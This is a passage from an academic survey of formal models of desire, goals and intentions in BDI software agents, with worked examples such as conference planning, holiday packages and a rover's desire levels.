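This flexibility can make an agent ignore too much. In a medical example, a surgeon's rule for wanting to operate has several conditions. The two most important, which matter equally, are that the patient is in danger of death and is not allergic to anaesthetic. The surgeon considers only information she trusts completely, so she disregards a nurse's report of an allergy. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi defend the operation by arguing that the patient would otherwise die. However, the surgeon disregards the report because she does not fully trust the nurse, without comparing the risk of an allergic reaction with the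 risk of not operating.

The resulting desires may conflict. To select goals, the agent considers subsets of its desires for which it has a sufficiently reliable plan. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi require it to adopt as its goal set a subset that it likes at least as much as any other such subset.

Suppose Ana also wants to go to her brother's birthday party, which takes place at home during the conference. Let attending have a utility of 1, saving 0.6 and the party 0.5. The sets of one or more desires that she can achieve are:

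| Possible goal set | Sum of utilities | Lowest utility in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Attend | 1 | 1 |
| Save | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Party | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Save and party | 1.1 | 0.5 |

If the program adds up the utilities, it chooses to save and go to the party. A BOID agent that gave attending the highest priority would choose to attend, which would block both other desires.

The answer also depends on how the program scores a set of desires. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi also define a more cautious score, which is the utility of the least useful desire in the set when all the desires in it are simply present. Under this score, attending scores highest, and saving alone scores higher than saving and going to the party, which is odd because the second set satisfies one more desire.

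With ungraded desires, the goal set contains "save" and "party" but not their utilities or order, though goals can keep degrees in the full framework. The original desires stay in a separate set, so the program can choose again if the party moves to another week. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi specify the conditions the chosen set must meet but leave the procedure for finding it to the designer.

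### Reading goals off ordered lists

Governatori and colleagues do not begin with a separate collection of desires. They derive desires, goals and intentions from rules that list acceptable outcomes in order of preference. Ana might have two such rules:

*If the organisers invite her: travel ⊙ join online ⊙ read the papers.*

*If her savings are low: do not travel ⊙ travel by coach.*

The symbol ⊙ means "or, failing that". If both conditions hold and neither list takes precedence, travelling and not travelling are both desires, because desires may conflict. But neither list supplies a goal until Ana decides which matters more.

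Suppose she gives precedence to the conference list. Travelling then becomes a goal, and not travelling is no longer even a desire. The savings list now supplies its second option, travelling by coach, as a goal. Governatori and colleagues hold that once an agent has explicitly preferred one rule, it would be irrational to conclude that the agent also has the opposite desire. In this logic, directly opposed desires coexist only while the agent has not ranked them. This restriction fits ordinary desires poorly. On the Friday of the concert, Ana still wanted to stay in after deciding that her desire to go out was stronger.

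Now suppose Ana learns that she cannot travel after all, and that her employer forbids staff to join online. The program reads the conference list as follows:

| Attitude | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Any option whose opposite is not on a stronger list | Travel, join online, read the papers |
| Goal | The most preferred of these desires | Travel |
| Intention | The most preferred option that her beliefs do not rule out | Join online |
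| Social intention | The most preferred option that neither her beliefs nor a norm rules out | Read the papers |

A goal in this sense may be impossible to achieve, so the intentions come closer to what most designers call goals. The rule keeps the options in order, so the program can find the next one whenever one fails. Governatori and colleagues prove that the computation time grows only in proportion to the size of the set of rules. Like any ranking, the list does not show how large the gaps between the options are.

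A designer can also let an agent derive new motives from its existing motives and beliefs. In one example, Alice desires to visit John and usually brings him chocolates when she visits, so the program infers that she desires to bring him chocolates. Governatori and colleagues accept that a patient who goes to the dentist knowing it will hurt intends to suffer some pain.

### Making raw desires practical

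Ana's rules already contain options that she could plan for. In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason examine an earlier step, in which an agent turns a general desire into something specific enough to pursue. They represent motives as default rules with priorities. For example, hunger makes eating desirable unless a stronger motive opposes it.

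In their main example, a traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds he has forgotten his toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime and knows this requires toothpaste, so he acquires a secondary desire to have some. He doesn't know where to buy it and has no time to find out. His plan fails, but it leaves him with a desire to know where a drugstore is. When he later happens to pass one, he recognises the opportunity and completes the plan.

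The secondary desire, to buy toothpaste, remains linked to the desire that produced it. If the traveller no longer wants to brush his teeth, the secondary desire disappears, and any motive that outranks brushing also outranks buying toothpaste. A plain list containing "concert" and "ticket" lacks this connection between ends and means.

Wassel and Thomason also discuss a computer scientist who is invited to speak at a conference that overlaps with a family reunion and a house move. Attending becomes a provisional goal. When she plans, she finds that no plan includes both the talk and the reunion, so she must choose by priority. But she can fit the most important parts of the move around the conference. Planning can therefore reveal which desires actually conflict. If Ana found a cheap coach and a friend with a spare room, she might be able to attend and still save money.

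People often compromise when their desires conflict, and Wassel and Thomason acknowledge that their rules do not represent this well. They describe a dieter who is equally tempted to eat cheesecake and to keep to his diet. A low-calorie dessert would be a reasonable compromise, but he has no desire for one, and the rules produce only outcomes that some motive favours. Similarly, Ana might compromise by attending for a single day, but Governatori and colleagues' method could recommend this only if somebody had put it on the list.

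### Where the priorities come from

A critic could object that these designs do not explain why an agent prefers one thing to another, because the designer now writes the priorities that produce the goals instead of writing the goals directly. The papers give this objection some support. Governatori and colleagues say that an agent's designer typically supplies the lists of outcomes, though other rules can generate them. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi take the utilities as given. Broersen and colleagues say that if a programmer builds a BOID agent with standard rule-based software, BOID becomes a "design heuristic" for grouping rules and choosing priorities.

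Defenders can reply that the priorities are now explicit and easier to revise. In one version of Broersen and colleagues' prototype, a four-letter code sets the order of the components. A designer can run the same rules for a social agent and a selfish one and compare the results. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) likewise defines an agent's type by how it resolves conflicts. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) presents a later version of the architecture as part of a project to make explicit how agents reason when they adopt and prioritise goals.

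The extra layer also reduces the number of choices the designer has to make, because one set of priorities can cover many situations. If an agent has ten possible desires, each active or inactive, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A designer who chose the goals by hand would have to choose them for each combination, and again whenever a change in the agent's beliefs altered which desires conflicted. With a ranking of the ten desires and a way to detect conflicts, the program can work out the goals in every case.

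The reply is less convincing about revision. The designer, not the agent, has to revise most of these priorities. Wassel and Thomason say their approach would need a mechanism for updating priorities, and they do not expect this to be easy. Changing BOID's order also has wide effects. If a designer puts desires above obligations so that Ana can attend the conference, the program will also break any other promise that conflicts with one of her desires. To make it break only minor promises, and only for strong desires, the designer would have to give it some measure of how much each promise matters and how strong each desire is.

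## Agents that store degrees of desire

Some designers give each of an agent's desires a number, but it is hard to say what the number means. A value of 0.8 could be a place in a ranking, an amount of satisfaction, or a measure of how soon the agent should attend to something. The meaning determines which calculations are appropriate. For example, a program can compare two places in a ranking, but averaging one of them with a price makes little sense.

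### Desire and rejection in the graded BDI model

Casali, Godo and Sierra (2008), in *A Logical Framework to Represent and Reason about Graded Preferences and Intentions*, describe a travel program for María, who lives in Buenos Aires and wants a few days' rest. She would be very happy in the mountains and fairly happy rafting, and she does not want to travel more than 1,000 kilometres. The program stores her wishes as minimum degrees on a scale from 0 to 1:

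- She desires a mountain holiday to degree 0.8.
- She desires rafting to degree 0.6.
- She desires both together to degree 0.95.
- She rejects going farther than 1,000 kilometres to degree 0.7.

The last item is a negative desire. With only positive degrees, the program would give 0 both to what María dreads and to what she has never thought about. Casali and colleagues therefore use separate scales for desire and rejection. María is indifferent to something if she has neither a positive nor a negative desire for it.

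The model uses two kinds of logic. A statement about the holiday, such as "María goes rafting", is simply true or false in each possible world. A statement about her desires, such as "María desires to go rafting", can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. To define these degrees, Casali and colleagues give each world *w* a number π⁺(*w*) for how satisfying María would find it and a number π⁻(*w*) for how strongly she rejects it. The degree to which she desires φ is then the lowest positive number among the worlds in which φ is true:

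*D⁺φ = min { π⁺(w) : φ is true in w }*

The degree of rejection, D⁻φ, is the lowest value of π⁻ among the same worlds. These positive numbers would give María the desires listed above:

| World | π⁺ |
|---|---|
| Mountains and rafting | 0.95 |
| Mountains without rafting | 0.8 |
| Rafting somewhere else | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 |

Her desire for the mountains has degree 0.8, the lower of 0.95 and 0.8. This is the satisfaction she can count on if she knows only that she will be in the mountains. Her desire for "mountains or rafting" has degree 0.6.

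María can also compare desires without giving a number. She tells the program that she wants to climb at least as much as she wants to be in the mountains. In the many-valued logic, an if-then statement whose parts have degrees *x* and *y* is true to degree min(1, 1 − *x* + *y*), so it is fully true exactly when *y* is at least *x*. The program can therefore store her comparison as an if-then statement and infer that she desires climbing to a degree of at least 0.8.

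María had to give the degree for mountains and rafting together herself, because the separate degrees imply only that it is at least 0.8. Casali, Godo and Sierra's *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences* shows that, in a later version of the model, a program could consistently calculate such a degree from the separate degrees *x* and *y* as *x* + *y* − *xy*. For María this gives 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.92, close to her own 0.95. But the formula, though consistent, would not fit someone who thinks rafting is only fun in the mountains.

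#### What happens when desires conflict

The basic logic allows María to desire and reject the same thing. She desires a faraway mountain to a degree of at least 0.8 because it is a mountain, and rejects it to a degree of at least 0.7 because it is far away. Casali and colleagues consider this an accurate description of a package with one very attractive part and one very unattractive part.

The logic works less well when an agent desires both something and its opposite. Suppose a designer records that Ana desires to go to the concert to degree 0.9 and desires not to go to degree 0.6. In every world she either goes or does not, so every world has a positive number of at least 0.6. It follows that she desires every statement to at least 0.6, including that the concert hall burn down. Conflicting goals caused the same problem in the logics of accessible worlds. The designer can avoid it here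 by replacing the desire not to go with a desire for "Ana is at home", and recording only in the agent's beliefs that she cannot be in both places. This works because the degrees in this model do not depend on what the agent believes is feasible.

Casali and colleagues offer three stricter versions of the logic for designers who want more consistency. They compare them by supposing that María breaks her ankle and now rejects climbing to degree 1:

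| Version | What it forbids | María's desire to climb |
|---|---|---|
| BD1 | Desiring both φ and its opposite, or rejecting both | It can stay alongside the rejection |
| BD2 | Degrees of desire and rejection for φ that add up to more than 1 | The program has to revise it |
| BD3 | Any desire for what María rejects, and any rejection of what she desires | The program has to revise it |

Under BD2 or BD3, the program might delete her desire to climb. BD1 seems closer to ordinary life, since a climber with a broken ankle usually still wants to climb, and the program will need that desire when her ankle heals. BD2 also requires the two scales to share a unit, because it treats a desire of 0.6 as compatible with a rejection of 0.4 but not with one of 0.5.

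#### Choosing between Mendoza and La Cumbrecita

To form an intention, the program first looks for feasible plans. It must believe, at least to some threshold degree, that a plan will achieve one of María's positive desires. It must also be certain that the plan's preconditions hold and that its results include nothing she rejects. For each plan that passes, the program calculates

*intention degree = (d + (1 − c)) / 2*,

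where *d* is the degree of desire for the goal and *c* is the plan's cost on a scale from 0 to 1. As Casali, Godo and Sierra (2009) explain, the degree of an intention measures the trade-off between the cost and the benefit of achieving a goal.

A package to Mendoza offers mountains and rafting at a cost of 0.60. One to La Cumbrecita offers only mountains, at a cost of 0.55. Their scores are

Mendoza: (0.95 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.675

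La Cumbrecita: (0.80 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.625

so the program recommends Mendoza. San Rafael offers the same activities as Mendoza but costs 0.70, which also gives it 0.625.

The formula ranks plans in the same order as *d − c*. It therefore treats an extra 0.1 of desire as worth an extra 0.1 of cost, which a ranking of María's desires could not justify. If she had given mountains with rafting a degree of 0.84 instead of 0.95, her ranking would be the same, but Mendoza's score would fall to 0.62 and the program would recommend La Cumbrecita. The choice depends on the size of the gap between 0.8 and 0.95. The program gets these numbers from an interface that helps María express her preferences, and the example has no equivalent of the lotteries that decision theorists use to measure such gaps.

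The recommendation also depends on how costs are scaled. Suppose the agency also sells a day trip to a nearby park, which María desires to degree 0.4 and which has a cost of 0.04. It scores 0.68 and narrowly beats Mendoza. If each cost is a fraction of the price of the most expensive package, and the agency adds a cruise at twice the previous highest price, all the other costs halve. The day trip's score then rises to 0.69 and Mendoza's to 0.825, so the program recommends Mendoza again, although neither the prices of the two trips nor María's desire for them has changed.

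The program uses its belief in success only for the threshold, not in the formula. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the operator in Mendoza often cancels without a refund, so the program's belief that the trip will go ahead is only 0.72. For San Rafael, it is 0.98. Both trips pass the threshold, and Mendoza still scores higher, at 0.675 to 0.625. If the program multiplied the degree of desire by the chance of success, the scores would be about 0.54 for Mendoza and 0.62 for San Rafael. Casali and colleagues present the average as only one possible formula, suited to an agent for which desire and cost matter equally, so a designer could add the chance of success.

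The procedure makes even less use of the degree of rejection. María rejects journeys over 1,000 kilometres to degree 0.7, but the procedure would exclude the same packages if the degree were 0.1. To let a superb mountain make up for a slightly longer journey, the designer would have to subtract the degree of rejection from the package's score instead of using it to exclude packages.

### Desire degrees that depend on beliefs

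Casali and colleagues' model starts from degrees of desire that a user supplies. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi (2010), in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation*, object that this model and similar ones do not explain how these degrees arise or depend on beliefs. Their own framework, discussed earlier in its ungraded form, uses rules to calculate the degrees.

It represents beliefs with possibility theory. Each world has a degree of possibility, where 1 means that nothing the agent has learned counts against that world. The agent's degree of belief in φ is 1 minus the highest possibility of any world in which φ is false. Unlike probabilities, the possibilities of φ and its negation can both be 1. An agent that knows nothing about the weather gives both rain and dry weather a possibility of 1, so its degree of belief in each is 0.

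In their example, Dr Gent learns from the chair of a conference in Lisbon that his paper has been accepted, and believes this to degree 1. His co-author, Dr Flaky, says he can no longer go and present it. Dr Flaky often changes his mind, so Dr Gent believes him only to degree 0.75. A rule becomes active to the lower of two degrees, his belief in its factual condition and his desire for anything else it requires him to want:

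- If the paper is accepted, he desires to pay the registration fee. The degree is 1.
- If the paper is accepted and Dr Flaky is unavailable, he desires to present it. The degree is min(1, 0.75) = 0.75.
- If the paper is accepted and he desires to present it, he desires to have a plane ticket and a hotel room. The degree is min(1, 0.75) = 0.75.

The program finds these degrees in rounds. It starts with every world at 0 and raises each world to the degree of the most active rule whose result is true in it. The first round produces the desires to pay and to present, the second produces the desire for the ticket and room, and the third changes nothing, so the program stops. Dr Gent desires the ticket and the room together to degree 0.75, but each separately to degree 0, because a ticket is worth nothing to him without a room, a talk or a registration.

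Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi describe their desires as "justified", and their degrees are best understood as measuring how well an agent's beliefs and other desires support a desire, not how much the agent would like what it desires. Dr Gent desires to pay a fee more than he desires to give his talk only because he is surer that the paper has been accepted than that Dr Flaky is unavailable. If Dr Flaky produced a doctor's note, Dr Gent's desire to present might rise to 1 even if he looked forward to the talk no more than before. In Jeffrey's theory, a change in belief can also change a degree of desire, as with Ana's picnic, but it does so by changing what she expects the picnic to be worth.

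A designer can introduce strength of desire by adding a desire with a fixed degree. Suppose Dr Gent desires a trip to Lisbon to degree 0.4, and the rule for presenting the paper also requires this desire. His desire to present is then min(0.75, 0.4) = 0.4. It stays at 0.4 no matter how much more he trusts Dr Flaky, because only the lower degree counts. To find the lower degree, the program has to compare a degree of belief with a degree of desire. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi explicitly assume that the two are comparable. This is a strong assumption, because it is hard to say what would make someone's desire for a trip weaker than his belief in a colleague's excuse.

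#### Possibility before desirability

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's agent turns desires into goals by comparing sets of desires. It finds the highest possibility that any set has, then adopts the most desirable set with that possibility. They call their agents "pragmatic and risk-averse".

An agent that follows this rule is so averse to risk that it will choose a weak desire that is fully possible to satisfy over a strong one that it slightly doubts it can satisfy. For example, Dr Gent hears a rumour from a colleague that the hotels in Lisbon are full, but believes it only to degree 0.2. The possibility of getting a room falls to 0.8. Paying the registration fee is still fully possible, so the rule leaves the ticket and the room out of his goals. It would do so even if his desire to pay were 0.1, because possibility takes absolute priority over desirability.

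The rule is less restrictive when an agent has little evidence against any of its options, because they are then all fully possible and the agent chooses among them by desirability. A designer could also accept a lower level of possibility, such as 0.8. The ticket and room would then be eligible, but adding them would not raise the score of Dr Gent's goal set. A set scores at least as high as its most desired member, and paying the fee already scores the maximum of 1. Unlike a sum of utilities, this score does not always rise when an agent satisfies more of its desires.

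### Why wanting "tea or coffee" depends on the worse drink

Both models give a desire for "φ or ψ" the lower of the degrees for φ and ψ. *The Strength of Desires* defends this by comparing desires with beliefs. Each new belief rules out some worlds the agent considered possible, whereas each new desire adds worlds the agent would find satisfactory. If Nora likes both tea and coffee, there are more ways to please her than if she liked only tea.

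"Or" therefore works differently in beliefs and desires. Nora can believe that the café serves tea or coffee without believing either that it serves tea or that it serves coffee. But if she wants "tea or coffee" in the sense that either would please her, she wants tea and she wants coffee, so her desire for "tea or coffee" cannot be stronger than her desire for whichever drink she wants less. Casali and colleagues make this argument in practical terms, saying that an agent asking for either outcome must be ready to accept the less desired one.

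Suppose tea would satisfy Nora to 0.9 and coffee to 0.4. Her desire for "tea or coffee" has degree 0.4. Jeffrey's formula instead takes an average weighted by probability. If she gets one of the drinks and the chance that it is tea is 0.75, the desirability is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775.

If the chance of tea rises to 0.99, the desirability rises to 0.895, but the minimum is still 0.4. Possibility theorists call this minimum a guaranteed possibility, because Nora is sure of at least that much satisfaction if the statement is true. The minimum is a suitable measure when Nora knows only that a waiter may bring either drink, but it is much less suitable for a machine that almost always dispenses tea.

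Taking the minimum assumes less about the numbers than averaging does. If Nora gave tea 0.6 and coffee 0.5, coffee would still determine the result, and the program would need no probabilities. As long as the program only takes minimums and compares them on one scale, only the order of the degrees matters.

The drawback is that a single bad possibility can reduce a desire to 0. "Nora has tea" is also true in a world where somebody has laced the tea with arsenic. If that world has a satisfaction of 0, her desire for tea is 0 as well. If her desire for tea has degree 0.9, her desire for tea with arsenic must be at least 0.9, because every world where she has poisoned tea is a world where she has tea. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) derives the same property in a logic without numbers, where anyone who desires φ also desires "φ and ψ".

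Casali and colleagues' second scale partly solves this problem. Under the permissive version, BD1, Nora can desire tea to degree 0.9 and reject poisoned tea to degree 1, and the program will filter out plans that poison her. Under BD2, the second scale does not help, because a world she fully rejects must have a positive number of 0, which again reduces her desire for tea to 0.

Satisfying two harmless desires together can also be worse than satisfying either one alone. Nora might enjoy tea or coffee but not a mixture of the two. The minimum rule cannot represent this, because it makes the degree for "tea and coffee" at least as high as the degree for either. Dubois, Lorini and Prade describe such cases in *Nonmonotonic desires* and make a first attempt at a model that allows for them.

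The same team also studies how an agent should revise its desires. According to *The Strength of Desires*, it is normally irrational to desire both something and its opposite, so an agent that acquires a new desire may have to give up an old one. In *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, Dubois and colleagues give each set of desires a level of unacceptability, which corresponds to the level of inconsistency in a set of beliefs. The requirement on desires is milder than consistency among goals. Ana can desire both to be at the concert and to be at home, provided that each desire leaves out some unsatisfactory worlds. *The Strength of Desires* also explicitly distinguishes desires from goals.

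### Ordering worlds without numbers

A designer can leave the numbers out if the minimum uses only the order of the degrees. Lorini ranks worlds twice, by how plausible and by how desirable an agent finds them. An agent desires φ if φ is false in all the least desirable worlds. The agent *strongly* desires φ if every world in which φ is true is more desirable than every world in which it is false.

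Suppose Ana's Friday could end in three ways. From most to least desirable, she could hear the concert, spend the evening at home or get stuck at work. She desires both the concert and the evening at home, since neither involves getting stuck at work. Only her desire for the concert is strong, because the evening at home is worse than one of its alternatives, the concert. This model therefore represents her conflicting desires without using degrees. It also shows that she wants the concert more, but not how much more.

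This definition of desire still considers the worst case. As long as some world is least desirable, an agent desires φ exactly when it prefers the worst world where φ is true to the worst world where φ is false. Lorini also defines an optimistic preference, which compares the best worlds. Realistic versions of both preferences consider only the worlds that the agent finds most plausible. Nora does not seriously expect the arsenic, so it does not affect her realistic preference for tea.

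It also leaves out more ordinary risks. Ana's picnic was worth 8 in dry weather and 0 in wet, and lunch indoors was worth 5. If the chance of rain is 0.45, dry weather is still more plausible, so under a realistic preference she compares 8 with 5 and chooses the picnic. But the picnic's expected value is 0.55 × 8 = 4.4, less than the 5 for lunch indoors.

Unlike da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, Lorini keeps the two rankings independent, so a change in an agent's beliefs does not by itself change its desires, though new information can prompt a separate revision of them. In his example, two autonomous vehicles meet at a crossroads, and one learns that the other is an ambulance. The first vehicle may then rank every world in which the ambulance loses no time above every world in which it does. Under a more conservative revision, it would take only the least desirable of the worlds in which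 the ambulance loses time and move them to the bottom of the ranking.

Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, use a similar pair of rankings but define desires by the most desirable worlds. An agent's goals are whatever is true in all of those worlds, and its desires must be consistent. On Friday, Ana's goal is therefore the concert, not the evening at home. They also define conditional goals. If there is no concert, the most desirable world left is the evening at home, so staying in is her goal under that condition. An agent that keeps the whole ranking can therefore find a new goal when the hall cancels, even though it had only one goal before.

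### Desire levels that rise with neglect

In all the models so far, a desire keeps its degree until the agent's beliefs or desires change. In *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2018), the level of a desire instead rises while the agent neglects it. The architecture combines a BDI agent with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when their effects are uncertain and the agent's sensors are unreliable.

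The agent does not know which state the world is in, so it assigns each possible state a probability. The designer writes a satisfaction function that gives each state a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it satisfies a goal. If a rover assigns a probability of 0.8 to being at its charging station, which fully satisfies its goal, and 0.2 to being at a place that satisfies the goal to 0.5, its expected satisfaction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

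In the basic version, the agent updates the desire level D(*g*) of every goal *g* after each action:

*new D(g) = old D(g) + 1 − current satisfaction of g*

A fully satisfied goal keeps its level, while the level of a completely unsatisfied goal rises by 1. The goal with the highest level becomes the agent's intention. The agent reconsiders its intention only when the average recent gain in satisfaction falls below a threshold, to prevent it from switching back and forth.

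Suppose the rover's goals are to recharge, to collect soil and to measure the temperature, with starting levels of 2, 1.5 and 1. It remembers the last two satisfaction levels of its intention, and its threshold is 0.05. The table gives the new desire level after each update, with the current satisfaction in brackets:

| Update | Intention | Recharge | Collect soil | Measure temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
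| 1 | Recharge | 2.5 (0.5) | 2.3 (0.2) | 1.6 (0.4) |
| 2 | Recharge | 2.7 (0.8) | 3.1 (0.2) | 2.2 (0.4) |
| 3 | Recharge | 2.7 (1.0) | 3.9 (0.2) | 2.8 (0.4) |
| 4 | Recharge | 2.7 (1.0) | 4.7 (0.2) | 3.4 (0.4) |
| 5 | Collect soil | 2.8 (0.9) | 5.1 (0.6) | 4.0 (0.4) |
| 6 | Collect soil | 3.0 (0.8) | 5.1 (1.0) | 4.6 (0.4) |
| 7 | Collect soil | 3.3 (0.7) | 5.1 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.4) |

The soil goal's level overtakes the recharging goal's at the second update, but the rover keeps charging because satisfaction of the recharging goal is still rising. At the fourth update that satisfaction has stopped rising, so the rover turns to the soil. By the seventh, the soil goal is fully satisfied, and the temperature goal, which started last, has the highest level and becomes the next intention.

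#### Urgency and importance

These levels behave more like a record of past neglect than like the kind of emotion Rens and Moodley suggest they could represent. After the sixth update, collecting soil has the highest level even though it is completely satisfied. Rens and Moodley acknowledge that it is unrealistic for levels never to fall, but point out that only the differences between levels matter.

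Such a record is useful for tasks an agent has to repeat, such as charging a battery. A program that managed Ana's Fridays this way would send her to concerts for a few weeks and then keep her at home as the level for staying in rose. That might suit her, but it would not show that she had come to want an evening at home more than a concert on any particular Friday.

The basic rule also ignores importance, since the levels of a trivial goal and a vital one both rise by 1 when the goals are completely unsatisfied. In an extended version, each goal has a weight, and its level rises by the weight multiplied by (1 − satisfaction). Suppose the rover gives recharging a weight of 0.9 and tidying its tools a weight of 0.1. If recharging is satisfied to 0.95 and tidying is completely neglected, recharging's level rises by 0.045 per update and tidying's by 0.1. Even a minor goal will therefore get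 its turn, which is the purpose of the design. But if this continues for 1,000 updates, perhaps because the rover cannot reach its tools, tidying will be 55 ahead. If satisfaction with recharging then falls to 0.5, recharging will need about 158 updates to catch up.

Rens and Moodley found a related problem in which goals that were already intentions could keep rising in level and prevent other goals from replacing them. They therefore proposed another rule, under which a goal's level rises only while the agent is not pursuing it. They let the designer choose between the two rules.

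The extended agent can pursue several intentions at once if the designer has listed them as compatible. To choose an action, it multiplies the expected satisfaction of each intention by that intention's weight, adds the results and subtracts the expected cost. It looks a few steps ahead and accounts for the probabilities of different observations. Suppose recharging has a weight of 0.5 and collecting soil 0.3, and two moves cost the same. If moving towards the charging station leads to satisfactions of 0.9 for recharging and 0.2 for collecting soil, it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.51 before subtracting the cost. If moving towards the soil leads to 0.6 and 0.8, it scores 0.54, so the rover heads for the soil.

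This calculation uses the weights and satisfactions as utilities for planning, but not the desire levels, which help determine which goals the agent pursues. Adding these utilities makes sense only if the designer has chosen scales on which an extra 0.1 of satisfaction has a fixed meaning for each goal. The choice of scale also affects urgency. If the designer halves the dissatisfaction that the rover registers per metre of distance from the soil, the soil goal's level will rise half as fast.

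#### The two simulations

Rens and Moodley tested the extended agent, without its library of stored plans, in two simulated environments. The agent looked three steps ahead and began with all desire levels at zero. They ran ten trials for each setting.

In the first test, the agent moved around a grid of six by six squares for 100 actions, visiting the four corners and collecting twelve scattered items. Its movements and observations failed five percent of the time. It could pursue only one corner at a time but could combine a corner with collecting. Rens and Moodley tried seven sets of weights, of which four appear here. The results appear to be average numbers of visits and items per trial:

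| Weights | Corner visits | Items collected |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 per corner | 11 |
| One corner 0.5, collecting 0.5 | 4.6 to the weighted corner | 3.5 |
| Two corners 0.33 each, collecting 0.34 | 3.5 to each weighted corner | 1.6 |
| Every goal 0.2 | 2.2 to 2.5 per corner | 0.6 |

Rens and Moodley's results support the claim that changing the weights redirected the agent, but not their stronger conclusion that it pursued its goals with a dedication proportional to their weights. When the weight for collecting fell from 1 to 0.2, the number of items fell from 11 to 0.6, whereas a proportional fall would have left 2.2. In another run, a corner with a weight of 1 received a single visit, while two corners with weights of 0.5 received about four each. This makes sense if an agent with nothing else to do stays in its corner, but then the number of visits is a poor measure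 of dedication.

The satisfaction functions may explain why collecting did badly when all the weights were equal. Satisfaction with collecting was 1 minus a tenth of the distance to the nearest item, so it didn't depend on how many items the agent had. With twelve items on 36 squares, one was probably close by for much of the trial. Satisfaction would then have been high, and the goal's level would have risen slowly.

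In the second test, the agent managed three batteries for 50 actions. A battery lost a volt per time step while it was in the pack and gained one while it was out. One goal was to keep the pack's total between 3 and 9 volts, and the other was to charge the batteries. Rens and Moodley measured how often the pack was within range:

| Weight for voltage / charging | Goals pursued together | Goals pursued separately |
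|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 65.8% | 53.6% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 56.6% | 48.8% |

Allowing the agent to pursue both goals together helped most when their weights were equal, when it had both as intentions 82 percent of the time. Raising the weight on voltage from 0.5 to 0.8 kept the voltage in range less often in both columns, perhaps because a pack needs charged batteries to stay in range. A designer who cared most about voltage would therefore have done better here with equal weights.

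Rens and Moodley fairly describe the approach as feasible. They do not report the spread across the ten trials, so the difference between 50 and 52 percent may be chance. They also do not say which update rule they used or compare the agent with one that had fixed priorities. Without that comparison, the simulations cannot show how much of the agent's behaviour was due to its rising desire levels rather than its weights and planner.

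## What a goal set loses, and when the loss is harmless

A designer who stores degrees of desire has to obtain the numbers, keep them on comparable scales and choose a formula for combining them. A goal set avoids this work. To see what it costs, suppose that Ana has three desires about Saturday:

- *p*: to take a day trip to the coast
- *q*: to have lunch with her brother in town
- *r*: to see a film in town that evening

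She can have lunch and see the film on the same Saturday, but the trip lasts until late and rules out both. Compared with an empty Saturday, the trip is worth 10 to her, and lunch and the film are worth 6 each. We could derive such weights from her choices between lotteries. The weights are additive, so lunch and the film together are worth 12.

### One strong desire against several weaker ones

If every option is certain, Ana should choose lunch and the film. But if her goals are all the desires whose weight reaches some threshold, no threshold gives her just those two. With a threshold of 6 or less, all three desires become goals, and they conflict. With a threshold above 6 and up to 10, only the trip becomes a goal, and with a higher one, nothing does.

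Another method is to take the strongest desire first and drop whatever conflicts with it. This selects the trip, which is worth 2 less than the best choice. A third method is to adopt as many compatible desires as possible, which gives the right answer here but not in two variants of the example:

| Situation | Value of the trip | Value of lunch and the film | Best choice | Strongest first | Most desires |
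|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip worth 10, everything certain | 10 | 12 | Lunch and film | Trip | Lunch and film |
| Trip worth 14, everything certain | 14 | 12 | Trip | Trip | Lunch and film |
| Trip worth 10 and certain, lunch and film each with a 0.5 chance | 10 | 6 | Trip | Trip | Lunch and film |

Ana's desires have the same order in the first two rows, with the trip first and the other two tied. Any rule that uses only this order and the conflicts between her desires will make the same choice in both rows, so it will be wrong in one of them. A ranking therefore leaves out the trade-off between one strong desire and several weaker ones.

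### Weighing risk

In the third row, Ana's brother may have to work and the film may sell out. The expected value of planning for both is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6,

so the trip is better by 4. If lunch and the film each have a chance *x* of working out, the pair is worth 12*x*, which exceeds 10 only when *x* is above 5/6, or about 0.83. An agent might know both probabilities exactly and still be unable to find this cut-off, because it is the ratio of two values, 10 and 12.

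A planner without weights could instead look for the plan most likely to achieve its goals. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, cite their earlier proof that this is guaranteed to maximise expected utility only if every outcome that achieves the goal has the same high utility and every other outcome has the same low utility.

Otherwise, an agent that maximises its chance of achieving the whole goal can choose a plan with lower expected value. Suppose Ana's goal for Saturday is to have lunch and see the film, each worth 6 to her, and she has two plans. The first gives her both with probability 0.5 and otherwise neither. The second gives her both with probability 0.4 and otherwise exactly one. The first is more likely to achieve the whole goal, but its expected value is 0.5 × 12 = 6, while the second is worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 6 = 8.4.

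### The pull of desires not chosen

Suppose again that everything seems certain and Ana plans lunch and the film. At breakfast on Saturday, her brother cancels, but she can still catch the train to the coast. If her assistant program stores only the goals "lunch" and "film", it will drop lunch and keep the film, which is worth 6. If it has also kept her desire for the trip, it can switch to the trip, which is worth 4 more.

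To make this switch, the program needs a record that she wants the trip more than the film. A ranking is enough here because only one weaker desire is left. If a friend then offered dinner before the film, and dinner was also worth 6 to her, the program would need the weights again.

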